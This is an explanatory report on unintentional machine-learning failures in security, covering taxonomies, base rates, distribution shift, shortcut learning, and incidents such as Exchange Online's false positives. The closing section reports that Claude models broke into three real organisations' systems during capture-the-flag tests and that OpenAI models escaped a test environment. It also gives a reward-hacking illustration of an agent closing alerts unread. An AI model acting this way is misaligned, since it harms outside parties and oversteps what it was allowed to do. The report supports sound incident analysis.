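# Unintentional failures of machine learning in security, and how data protection and explanation are used to trace them

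## Background: unintentional failures, attacks and the lifecycle of a model

In machine learning, developers supply examples and an algorithm works out a decision rule from them. Security organisations use it to filter email, flag malicious software and match faces. Attackers sometimes make these systems fail by tampering with the examples or crafting inputs that the rule gets wrong. The systems also fail without an attack, for example because someone labelled examples wrongly, conditions changed after launch, or the tests were easier than real use. An *intentional failure* is one that an adversary caused by acting on the system, its data or its inputs. An *unintentional failure* is harmful or wrong behaviour that no adversary caused.

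"Security settings" include cyber defence, where models sort email, files and network traffic, and policing and national security, where they match faces and help analysts with intelligence. Since 2025 they have also included security tests of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by running commands and using other software. Testers give these agents exercises in attack and defence, and a mistake in the setup can cause real, unintended damage.

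### How an email filter learns, and how it errs

A *classifier* is a model that sorts items into categories, such as malicious and harmless email. To build an email classifier, a company's staff might collect old messages and give each one a *label*, "malicious" or "harmless". During *training*, an algorithm runs the messages through the model, compares each output with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the difference. According to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, developers alternate training with validation until the model performs as required, then confirm the result on a separate *test set*.

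The test set must be independent of the training data. If copies of one newsletter appear in both, the filter can score well by memorising it. Even a fair test leaves much uncertain, because people usually cannot work out why a neural network gives its answers. Berghoff and colleagues conclude that nobody can be entirely sure such a system operates correctly under normal circumstances, "let alone in the presence of attacks".

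The filter can err in two directions. It can miss a malicious message, or it can flag a harmless one, which is a *false positive*. How much false positives matter depends on the *base rate*, the share of all messages that are in fact malicious. Suppose 100,000 messages arrive in a day and 1,000 of them are malicious, a base rate of 1%. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will quarantine 950 real threats and 990 innocent messages. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of malicious messages that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

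share of flagged messages that are malicious = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here, 49% of the flagged messages are real threats. If attackers lose interest and the base rate drops to 0.1%, the same filter with the same error rates catches 95 threats and flags 999 innocent messages, so less than 9% of the flagged messages are real threats.

Most filters produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a message goes to quarantine. A higher threshold means fewer blocked invoices and more missed attacks. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), which came out of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, treats the choice of threshold as a value judgement. It recommends that agencies write down which rates of false positives and misses they accept, and why. Without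 such a record, nobody can tell whether a morning of blocked invoices is a failure or within the error rates the company accepted.

### A taxonomy by intent

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) is a standard source for the distinction between intentional and unintentional failures. The group, from Microsoft and Harvard, wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to share one vocabulary. They define an intentional failure as one that an active adversary causes in order to get a wrong result, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That is, it correctly follows mathematics that does not capture what people wanted.

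They list eleven kinds of attack and six kinds of unintentional failure. Reward hacking and side effects are failures of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for good results. The security examples in the table are illustrative and don't describe real incidents.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Illustration from security |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The reward that designers specified differs from what they wanted | An agent earns points for each alert it closes, and closes them all without investigating |
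| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings on the way to its goal | An agent isolates one infected laptop by switching off the whole office network |
| Distributional shift | The system cannot adapt to conditions unlike those it has met | A filter that learned from English mail goes to work in a Portuguese branch |
| Natural adversarial examples | The system misreads an input that no attacker altered | A bank's genuine fraud warning looks so much like the fakes that the filter blocks it |
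| Common corruptions | Noise, tilt, zoom or fog spoils the input | A face matcher names the wrong person because rain has blurred the camera |
| Incomplete testing | Nobody tried the system in realistic conditions | A malware detector passes on clean laboratory machines, then flags the payroll software on real ones |

The paper's own cases come mostly from robots, games and images. A cleaning robot that earns reward only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. Two game-playing agents learned to avoid lava, then failed when the experimenters moved the lava slightly. As an example of incomplete testing, the paper cites the argument that defenders worry about an attacker altering a stop sign, although the wind is more likely to blow the sign down.

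The list's omissions reflect that background. It has no separate entry for wrong labels, perhaps the most ordinary fault an email filter can have, although Berghoff and colleagues cite work estimating that up to 30% of a data set can be accidentally mislabelled. Horvitz and colleagues adopt the taxonomy but add a failure it omits, in which AI systems that each passed their own tests can behave unexpectedly once someone connects them. The six kinds are therefore a starting vocabulary, and the broader definition at the head of this section is safer to use.

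In April 2025 Microsoft published a taxonomy of failures in AI agents that, unlike its earlier one, does not sort them by intent. It separates *security* failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from *safety* failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from those already familiar in other AI systems. Accidental and deliberate failures can therefore fall into the same category. In the white paper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues class incorrect permissions and insufficient isolation as security failures, yet a careless administrator can cause either without an attacker. They also note that an agent may drift from its owner's purpose "benignly", through problems in data or models, as well as through attack.

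Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) announced a June 2026 revision that added seven categories, nearly all of them attacks. The revision drew on a year of red teaming, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. Because red teamers will mostly find attacks, the additions are poor evidence of how often agents fail without an attacker.

### Nine stages, and a way for each to go wrong

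An investigator who knows the kind of failure still has to find where it arose, and a list of stages helps with that. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (TR 104 221, 2025), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, divides the *lifecycle* of a model into nine stages: data acquisition, data curation, model design, build, train, test, deployment, results and updates. Even if no one attacks it, the email filter can pick up a fault at any of these stages.

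In *data acquisition*, the company gathers mail from head office only, so the training data has no examples of how its overseas suppliers write. In *data curation*, which covers cleaning, converting and labelling, a tired employee labels a batch of real invoices as malicious. In *model design*, which sets what the algorithm will minimise, the designers count a blocked contract and a blocked advertisement as equally bad. During the *build*, a programmer introduces a bug that cuts off every message after the first page.

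In the *train* stage, someone might accidentally start the run on last year's copy of the data. ETSI considers training the most critical stage because it sets the baseline behaviour of the system. The *test* stage follows. ETSI describes the test set as a portion of the training data that developers have held back, so it shares any flaws that run through the whole collection. For example, if employees mislabelled invoices throughout, the test will count the filter as correct when it blocks them.

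At *deployment*, an administrator connects the filter to a mail server that formats messages differently from the one in the trial. At the *results* stage, staff take a quarantine notice as proof that the filter is right and delete the message without reading it. At the *updates* stage, if the company retrains the filter on the filter's own past decisions, old mistakes become training labels. If the company never retrains it, the filter becomes less accurate because of *drift*, a change over time in the incoming mail or in the correct way to classify it.

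ETSI focuses on security, and finds no challenges in model design and build beyond those of software in general. A list of unintentional failures must cover design, because reward hacking starts with the choice of what to minimise. ETSI treats build, train and test as one cycle that developers repeat, and a fault from one round can survive into the next. This makes a blocked invoice harder to explain, because the symptom appears near the end of the lifecycle and its cause may lie at the beginning.

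### The trouble with sorting by intent

A wrongly labelled message looks the same in the training data whether someone planted it deliberately or a clerk clicked the wrong button, and it causes the same mistake in the filter trained on it. An investigator therefore has to find the cause before classifying the failure as intentional or unintentional, which is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to help people respond. ETSI in effect accepts this by using "poisoned" both for data that someone corrupted on purpose and for data degraded by careless collection.

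Access records often do not show whether a failure was an attack. In seven of the eleven attacks that Siva Kumar and colleagues list, the attacker breaks no traditional rule of access. Poisoning is one of them, because the attacker can submit bad data just as an authorised user submits good data. An *integrity* check may not show this either. In this report, integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation. ETSI and Berghoff and colleagues define it more broadly, to include accuracy or correctness. This report uses the narrow sense because a file can arrive exactly as the labelling team sent it and still be full of wrong labels.

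Unintentional failures and attacks are usually said to call for different action. Horvitz and colleagues propose countering attacks with teams that persistently attack the system and methods that make it harder to fool. For unintentional failures, they propose testing the system under a thorough list of the conditions it will meet in use. The response afterwards also differs. If labels are wrong because a clerk misunderstood the instructions, the company rewrites the instructions, corrects the labels and retrains the model. If an attacker planted the labels, the company must also block the route the attacker used, preserve evidence and distrust everything else from the same source.

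The reply is sound, but it justifies the distinction at the end of an investigation and gives little guidance at the start. The sensible early steps are much the same in both cases: stopping the harm, going back to an earlier version of the model if there is a good one, and finding out where the suspect data came from. Treating a mistake as an attack wastes effort, but treating an attack as a mistake is worse, because the company corrects the label and leaves the attacker free to plant another. This is a reason to keep both explanations open until investigators can use the records to rule one out.

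Some official procedures make failures harder to trace because they require a judgement about intent first. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote Microsoft's severity guide for AI bugs, which staff use to decide how urgently to treat a reported problem. They based it on the 2019 taxonomy but limited it to "intentional/malicious behaviors". One attack it lists forces harmless email into the spam folder, which looks the same as an ordinary false positive to the person waiting for the email. An analyst investigating blocked invoices will therefore find a category in the guide only if an attacker, rather than a clerk, is responsible. Because the guide is a supplement for security incidents, the omission does not show that Microsoft neglected other failures, but it does mean that someone had to route them elsewhere before anyone knew the cause.

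### Three practices for finding the cause

*Lifecycle management* means keeping control of a model from the first collection of data to its retirement, with a record of each version, its tests and its changes. Horvitz and colleagues recommend documenting every stage and continuously monitoring the model in use, so that operators notice when conditions shift. With these practices, the company using the email filter would learn that the invoices began to disappear on the day of an update. It could then carry out a *rollback*, which means replacing a faulty model with an earlier version known to work.

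*Data protection* here means guarding training data against unauthorised change and keeping its *provenance*, the record of where the data came from and what people did to it. Berghoff and colleagues say that documenting how data was collected and prepared is mandatory for tracing problems back, and they warn that even data from a trustworthy source may be incorrect. A provenance record might show that all the bad invoice labels came from one employee in one week, but it would not by itself show whether the employee mislabelled them deliberately.

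An *explanation* is an account, in terms a person can follow, of what led a model to its output. For a blocked invoice, it might be a copy of the message with the words that raised the score highlighted. Horvitz and colleagues say that engineers who debug a system need explanations, as do operators and overseers. They also call for ways to measure how reliable explanations are, because an engineer who trusts a wrong one will look for the fault in the wrong place.

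## Theory: why models fail without an attacker

An investigator tracing a failure needs some idea of the possible causes. Research in statistics and computer security suggests four reasons why a model can pass its tests and then fail in use, even when nobody attacks the model itself: attacks are rare, the data changes, many different rules can fit the same examples, and an attack unlike any in the training data is hard to recognise.

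### Rare attacks and false alarms

An *intrusion detection system* monitors a computer or network and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that when intrusions are rare, even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms. The email filter in the background section had the same problem at a base rate of 1%. Network events are usually far more numerous than emails, and a much smaller share of them are attacks.

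Let *I* mean that an event is part of an intrusion and *A* that it triggers an alarm. An analyst looking at an alarm wants to know P(*I* | *A*), the probability of an intrusion given the alarm. Tests measure something else: the detection rate P(*A* | *I*) and the false-positive rate P(*A* | not *I*). Bayes' rule connects them. The probability that an event is both an intrusion and the trigger of an alarm equals P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*), and it also equals P(*A*) P(*I* | *A*). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(*A*) gives

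P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) / P(*A*).

Every alarm comes either from an intrusion or from a harmless event, so P(*A*) = P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A* | not *I*). If *b* is P(*I*), *t* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, then the probability that an alarm comes from an intrusion, P(*I* | *A*), is *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), the same formula used earlier for the email filter.

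Suppose a network produces one million events a day, 10 of which are attacks. A detection system catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. On an average day it raises 9.9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Better detection would hardly help, because catching every attack would add only 0.1 real alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate *f* has to fall to about *tb*, the detection rate times the share of events that are attacks. Here that is about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the 0.1% measured in the test.

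Axelsson's example was a small installation with a few tens of workstations. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of alarms are real. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with a detection rate of 100%.

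The algebra is correct, but the inputs are open to question. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and he assumed all intrusions were equally hard to detect. His view that operators stop trusting a system when half its alarms are false relied on research in power stations and other industrial plants, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

The result also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose the million events come from 1,000 machines, with 1,000 events each, and the 10 attacks hit 10 different machines. Counting machines instead of events raises the base rate from 0.001% to 1%. But if the system flags a machine whenever any of its events triggers an alarm, and false alarms occur independently, a harmless machine has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being flagged in a day. The analyst then faces about 626 harmless machines and 10 attacked ones. Grouping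 events by machine helps only if the system uses the combined events to classify machines more accurately.

One reply to Axelsson is that nobody has to treat an alarm as proof of an attack. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all. A second check can also help. If it removes 99% of the false alarms in the example and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 10 false and 9 real alarms remain each day, which one person can handle. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. A check that relies on the same evidence will tend to pass the same false alarms.

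A good test report can be misleading for the same reason. Developers often report a ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate, and neither rate depends on the base rate. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) built an artificial data set with a class ratio of 1 to 100 on which the curve looked excellent although a large share of the alarms were false. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) wants researchers to analyse false positives as closely as successful detections. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still lists the problem as a structural weakness of traditional systems.

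### Changes in the data

The calculation above relies on *t* and *f* being the same in use as in the test, which they are if the events in use resemble those in the test. Most training methods assume that all examples, past and future, are independent draws from one *distribution*, a fixed set of probabilities for every combination of input and label. *Distribution shift* means that the distribution in use differs from that of the training data.

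Write *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label, *p* for the distribution behind the training data and *q* for the distribution in use. There are two ways to split the joint probability:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*).

*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs alone, so *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*) while *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*). *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of programs that start calling certain system functions more or less often.

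*Label shift* is a change in the base rate, so *q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*) while *q*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x* | *y*). For example, malware may become more common while malicious and harmless files look as they did before. The correct probability that a given input is malicious still changes. If the base rate falls, as it did for the email filter, a message with a given wording is less likely to be malicious than before, and the old threshold will quarantine too many messages.

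*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and label, so *q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* | *x*). To distinguish it from label shift, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also requires that the appearance of each class, *p*(*x* | *y*), changes. As an example, Barbero and colleagues describe a new malware family that looks exactly like harmless software in every feature the model receives. Security researchers often use "concept drift" for any of these changes.

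A test set held back from old data cannot detect any of these shifts, because it estimates the average error of a model *h* under *p*, while the average error in use depends on *q*. A larger test set would only make the estimate under *p* more precise. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions an extreme case in which every label flips, so that whatever was malicious is now harmless and vice versa. A model that scored 98% on the old test set would still score 98% on it, but would be right only 2% of the time in use.

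Operators can often detect covariate or label shift by comparing new inputs with old ones. The comparison doesn't show which of the two has occurred, because a change in the mix of malicious and harmless items also changes the inputs overall. It can also miss concept shift, because the inputs can have the same distribution before and after the change, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out. Someone then has to label new examples to find the shift.

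Theorists have tried to limit how bad things can get. For any model whose error on an item is either 0 or 1,

error in use ≤ error on old data + distance between *p* and *q*,

where the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that *p* and *q* give to the same set of input–label pairs. If the old error is 2% and the distance is 5%, the new error is at most 7%. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) develops bounds of this general type for cases in which the same input can have different labels, as happens with noisy labelling or missing context. Such cases are common in security. A request for access to a phone's contacts is suspicious in a torch app and normal in a messaging app, as Barbero and colleagues note. The practical difficulty with the bound is that the distance involves the correct labels in use. Anyone who has enough of those to estimate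 it could measure the new error directly.

Real changes also seldom fit one category. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that covariate shift and label shift are each too narrow as assumptions for common tasks, and analyses shifts that combine the two. No method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between input and label, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* observes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same categories to large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and says that shifts can still cause unacceptable errors.

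In security, adversaries often cause distribution shift. Barbero and colleagues attribute drift in malware mainly to malware writers who change their programs to escape detection, and a failure that results from this is intentional under the definitions used here. But a software company that changes how its installer works can accidentally cause a shift of the same mathematical form, so evidence of a shift is not enough to establish an attack.

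### Many rules that fit the same data

Two models with the same test score can respond very differently to the same distribution shift. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains this by *underspecification*, where many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in use. The developer's procedure returns one of these models, and the test can't determine whether it is one that will behave well in use.

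A small invented data set shows how this happens. Each connection to a server has two features: whether it tries many passwords in a row, and whether it comes from a certain range of network addresses, R. All the attacks the developers collected came from R, and none of the harmless connections did.

| Many passwords? | From range R? | Correct label | Connections in the test | Connections in use |
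|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Attack | 100 | 10 |
| No | No | Harmless | 900 | 890 |
| Yes | No | Attack | 0 | 40 |
| No | Yes | Harmless | 0 | 60 |

One model flags connections that try many passwords, and another flags connections from R. Both score 100% in the test. In use, the password model is still always right, but the address model catches only 10 of the 50 attacks and raises 60 false alarms. Its accuracy is 90%, lower than the 95% a system would score by never raising an alarm.

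A rule that flags connections with both features also passes the test perfectly, as does one that flags connections with either feature. The training and test data contain only two of the four combinations, so a rule can give either answer for the other two, and 2² = 4 rules fit. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are more than a million combinations. A training set of 10,000 connections contains less than 1% of them, so more than 2^1,000,000 rules fit it.

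The address model has learned a *shortcut*, a rule that relies on a *spurious correlation*, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Arp and colleagues give a similar example, in which attacks come from one network region, and add that a correlation that is spurious for one purpose may be a valid signal for another. An address range is a poor general sign of attack, but it is useful to a company that wants to block one known group this week.

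D'Amour and colleagues also show that underspecification can arise even when the form of the model is exactly right. They simulated an epidemic with a standard set of equations, then fitted the same equations to its early days. In these equations, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so the data determine that difference but neither number separately. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 5 and β = 0.15 with *D* = 20 both give early growth of 0.1 a day, but about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. In the paper's simulations, some peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of *D* at which the fitting began.

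They found the same pattern in real data when they built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from people's genes, each using a different selection of genetic variants from groups that nearly always occur together. The models performed about equally well on people from the mostly British training population, but their performance varied much more on people outside it. How the models ranked in one group was only weakly related to how they ranked in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

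When several rules fit the training data, the design of the model affects which one it learns. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, position or the number of white pixels would each have been enough to tell them apart, since the moons were smaller. The network learned position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes. A convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture.

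In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues generated data with two features and varied how well each predicted the label and how easily a model could extract it. In one setting, the main feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models, which add up weighted features, showed little of this bias. Adding one layer of nonlinear units produced it, and further layers increased it. The paper's claim that the bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear designs seems too strong, because the proof covers two-layer networks under several approximations. The experiments do suggest, however, that collecting more of the same data won't remove the problem.

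Developers can test for underspecification by retraining the model several times, changing only the random numbers that set its starting point, and trying each version under the conditions in which the original failed. If the versions differ widely, the training data did not determine the behaviour. If they all fail in the same way, D'Amour and colleagues would suspect a *structural* mismatch, in which the best possible rule for the training data is wrong for real use.

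The second inference is less safe than the first, because agreement among the retrained versions does not rule out underspecification. In the invented example, if the address range is much easier to extract than the password pattern, every retrained network might learn the address rule, although the password rule fits the data just as well. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that retraining explores only some of the possible models.

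### Attacks unlike any in training

A new kind of attack is like a row of the table with no training examples. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that this makes intrusion detection a poor match for machine learning. Learning methods are good at recognising things that resemble earlier examples, but an intrusion detector's most valuable task is to find attacks that don't. The title refers to the *closed-world assumption* that every new item belongs to one of the classes in the training data.

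The usual way around this is *anomaly detection*, in which the system learns what normal activity looks like rather than what attacks look like. It estimates *p*(*x* | harmless) and raises an alarm when the value is below a threshold. This works only if attacks are unusual and harmless activity is not, and neither condition holds in networks. An attacker with a stolen password may do nothing out of the ordinary, and harmless activity can be unusual, as when staff install new software or a backup runs at an odd hour. Harmless events are so numerous that even a small share of unusual ones produces the flood of false alarms that Axelsson calculated.

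Systems that look for the signatures of known attacks, the alternative to machine learning, also miss new ones. The difficulty lies in the task, so dropping machine learning would not remove it. Axelsson reported that in a trial of signature-based detectors sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on previously unseen attacks.

Others accept Sommer and Paxson's argument and change the task. Lecture slides from Stanford, which list their paper as a source, recommend narrowing a system's scope, classifying known kinds of activity rather than looking for outliers, and processing alarms further before an analyst sees them. They also suggest using machine learning only to find informative features, then building a conventional detector from them. These measures are sensible, but adopting them concedes much of Sommer and Paxson's case, since a system with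 a narrow scope is no longer meant to find whatever is new.

Barbero and colleagues take a more ambitious approach and let the classifier abstain. Their system, Transcendent, measures how much a new file differs from past examples, then calculates what share of the past examples in its predicted class are at least as unusual. Suppose a model classifies a file as harmless, but only 3 of 1,000 earlier harmless files were at least as unusual. If that share, 0.003, is below the class's threshold, the system rejects the prediction and quarantines the file for an expert. This drops the closed-world assumption but creates work for experts. A system that rejects 0.1% of a million items a day sends them 1,000. Transcendent also fails when a new kind of malware has the same features as harmless software, because the file then does not look unusual.

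Arp and colleagues are more optimistic in a different way. They treat most failures of machine learning in security as general mistakes of method, such as unrepresentative data or unsuitable performance measures, and recommend a remedy for each. This is persuasive for mistakes a careful researcher can avoid, but they concede that sampling from the true distribution is sometimes impossible in security, and for future attacks it always is. Sommer and Paxson's argument therefore still mostly holds for systems that promise to catch any novel attack. It applies much less to filters for spam or familiar malware, where new items often resemble old ones.

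### From errors back to causes

The arguments above go from a cause to the errors it produces. An investigator has to work back from the errors to their cause, and the same errors can have several possible causes. In the email example, the share of quarantined messages that were real threats fell from 49% to 9% when the base rate dropped tenfold. A tenfold rise in the false-positive rate would produce the same fall. Counting the quarantined messages would distinguish the two, since there would be about 1,100 a day if the base rate had dropped and nearly 11,000 if the false-positive rate had risen.

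Barbero and colleagues say that it can be extremely difficult to determine how much error to attribute to each type of shift. Sometimes even a complete list of the system's decisions is not enough to identify the cause of the errors. In the invented example, the company could have deployed the good model, which relies on password attempts, but a programmer could have swapped the two columns of input data. The model would then receive the address range in place of the password feature. It would flag exactly the same connections as the address model, catching the same 10 attacks and raising the same 60 false alarms.

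In one case the fault arose when the developers collected their data, and they can fix it by gathering better examples and retraining. In the other it arose at deployment, so retraining on the same data would not help. An engineer could tell the two cases apart by bypassing the deployment code and giving the stored model a connection that tries many passwords from outside R. The good model will flag the connection and the address model will not.

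## Incident reports: what went wrong and how the cause was found

An engineer with the stored model can run a check like that one. Everyone else usually depends on an incident report, and the owner of the failed system usually writes it and decides what to include. The cases here come from email filtering, security tests of AI agents and police face matching. Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic investigated their own failures. The British government had an outside laboratory test its face-search software, so that case has a detailed public test record.

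### Genuine mail that looked like spam

Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, uses machine learning to stop dangerous messages. On 22 April 2025, one of its models began flagging genuine Adobe emails as spam, and customers received alerts about malicious links that in fact led to Adobe. Microsoft posts notices about such incidents, including this one (EX1061430), in an administration portal for customers, so most of the public record comes from press reports that quote them. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, Microsoft said the model had misjudged legitimate messages because of "their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks". Microsoft reprocessed the affected links and changed the model's logic, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam*. It posted its final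 update on 24 April.

The false alarms also caused a leak. ANY.RUN, a service for analysing suspicious files and links, saw a sharp rise in links to Adobe documents arriving from Microsoft's security software. It found that the software was wrongly flagging one family of Adobe addresses as malicious. Users had uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files with sensitive data from hundreds of companies, and ANY.RUN made the analyses private. ANY.RUN's finding is useful because it comes from outside Microsoft, but it confirms only which links the software flagged, not why.

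On 25 April, less than a day after the final update on Adobe, Exchange Online began to treat genuine Gmail messages as spam (EX1064599). Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* quotes an almost identical explanation from Microsoft. This time the company restored the previous version of the model. On 1 May, after watching the service's monitoring data, it announced that the rollback had worked. The fault had lasted a little over six days. Microsoft doesn't say in the quoted statements when it first noticed either problem, so the time from fault to discovery is unknown.

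Microsoft's explanation reveals little about the cause. Any filter that blocks a harmless message has in some way classed it as similar to harmful ones, so the same explanation would fit nearly every false positive. Someone may have mislabelled genuine Adobe mail in the training data. The data may have held so many fake Adobe messages that the model learned a shortcut, treating Adobe's name as a sign of spam. Or an engineer may have lowered the score at which the filter acts. Each of these causes needs a different repair, and the published statements rule out none of them.

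The rollback is better evidence. The false positives stopped once engineers restored the old model, which suggests that something in the new version was responsible. However, a change in the mail at the same time could have contributed, and the rollback doesn't show which difference between the versions mattered. In a Microsoft community forum thread, *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, an administrator described an email from Gmail that reached one recipient while the same email to another went into quarantine. This also suggests that the messages themselves were not the whole cause.

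Microsoft had said that the Adobe fault was limited to users whose mail went through the affected infrastructure. If the same was true of Gmail, the two recipients' mail may have passed through different versions of the model. Different settings for the two recipients could also produce the same result. Microsoft could have checked by running the email through both versions.

The timing also raises the possibility that the Adobe fix caused the Gmail fault. Digitpatrox reports that both faults began at 09:24 UTC, which might reflect a scheduled release. The matching times might also be a copying error, since TechRadar gives 09:04 for the Adobe fault. Microsoft's quoted statements neither confirm nor rule out a connection.

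In February 2026 Exchange Online again quarantined genuine mail. The symptoms were much the same, but Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), gives a different cause, an updated rule for recognising malicious web addresses. The fault ran from 5 to 12 February, about seven and a half days. Microsoft then published a preliminary post-incident report. A press summary of it, *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), describes a logic error in a system for detecting new password-stealing campaigns and adds that further bugs delayed the rollback.

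Some secondary accounts still blame machine learning. Rankiteo's *Microsoft Exchange Online Erroneously Flags Legitimate Emails as Phishing* (2026), written during the incident, attributes it to an overly aggressive model. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026), also written before the incident was resolved, reports Microsoft's own explanation, that a detection rule was at fault. An investigator who trusted the wrong account would start by searching the training data, when the fault lay in a rule that an engineer could read. Having a readable rule didn't make the repair quick, though, and this incident lasted longer than either of those in April 2025.

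### A test environment that was not closed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. Microsoft's customers could see that mail was missing, but nobody had complained about these break-ins, and Anthropic found them by searching its own records.

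The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, although the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the secret. When the models came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

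Under the definitions used here, this was an unintentional failure, since nobody set out to harm the three organisations. To them it would have looked like any other break-in, and they could hardly have told from their logs that the intruder was a misconfigured test. The case fits the category "insufficient isolation" in Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy.

Anthropic began looking because OpenAI had disclosed a different incident on 21 July. OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic's models, by contrast, used a connection that was already open. On 23 July Anthropic started to review its *transcripts*, the stored records of each agent's inputs, written reasoning and actions. It found suspicious runs and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had identified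 all three incidents. It notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published.

The earliest incidents date from April, so they went undiscovered for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Once Anthropic looked, it took about a day to find the incidents, whose traces had been stored for months. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

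Investigators need several sources to trace a failure like this. A network log can show that a machine contacted an outside address, but not whether the model treated that address as part of the exercise. The transcript contains the prompt, the actions and the model's written reasons, though those reasons may not accurately describe what produced its behaviour. To find out why the connection was open, investigators also need the configuration of the machines and an account of what each company thought the other had done.

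#### Six runs out of 141,006

The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six of them, about 1 in 23,500, led to break-ins. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had a working connection, so the break-in rate among those runs is unknown. It would be 1 in 1,000 if 6,000 runs had a connection, and 1 in 10 if 60 did. The six don't include runs in which a model reached the internet without breaking into anything.

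The count of six also depends on how thorough the search was. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 2,350 hours to read them all, so software presumably did much of the searching. Anthropic doesn't report how it tested the search or how often the search would miss a real incident. It could estimate the miss rate by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

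The six runs involved three models, which behaved differently when there were signs that a target was real.

| Model | Affected runs | The model's written reasoning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
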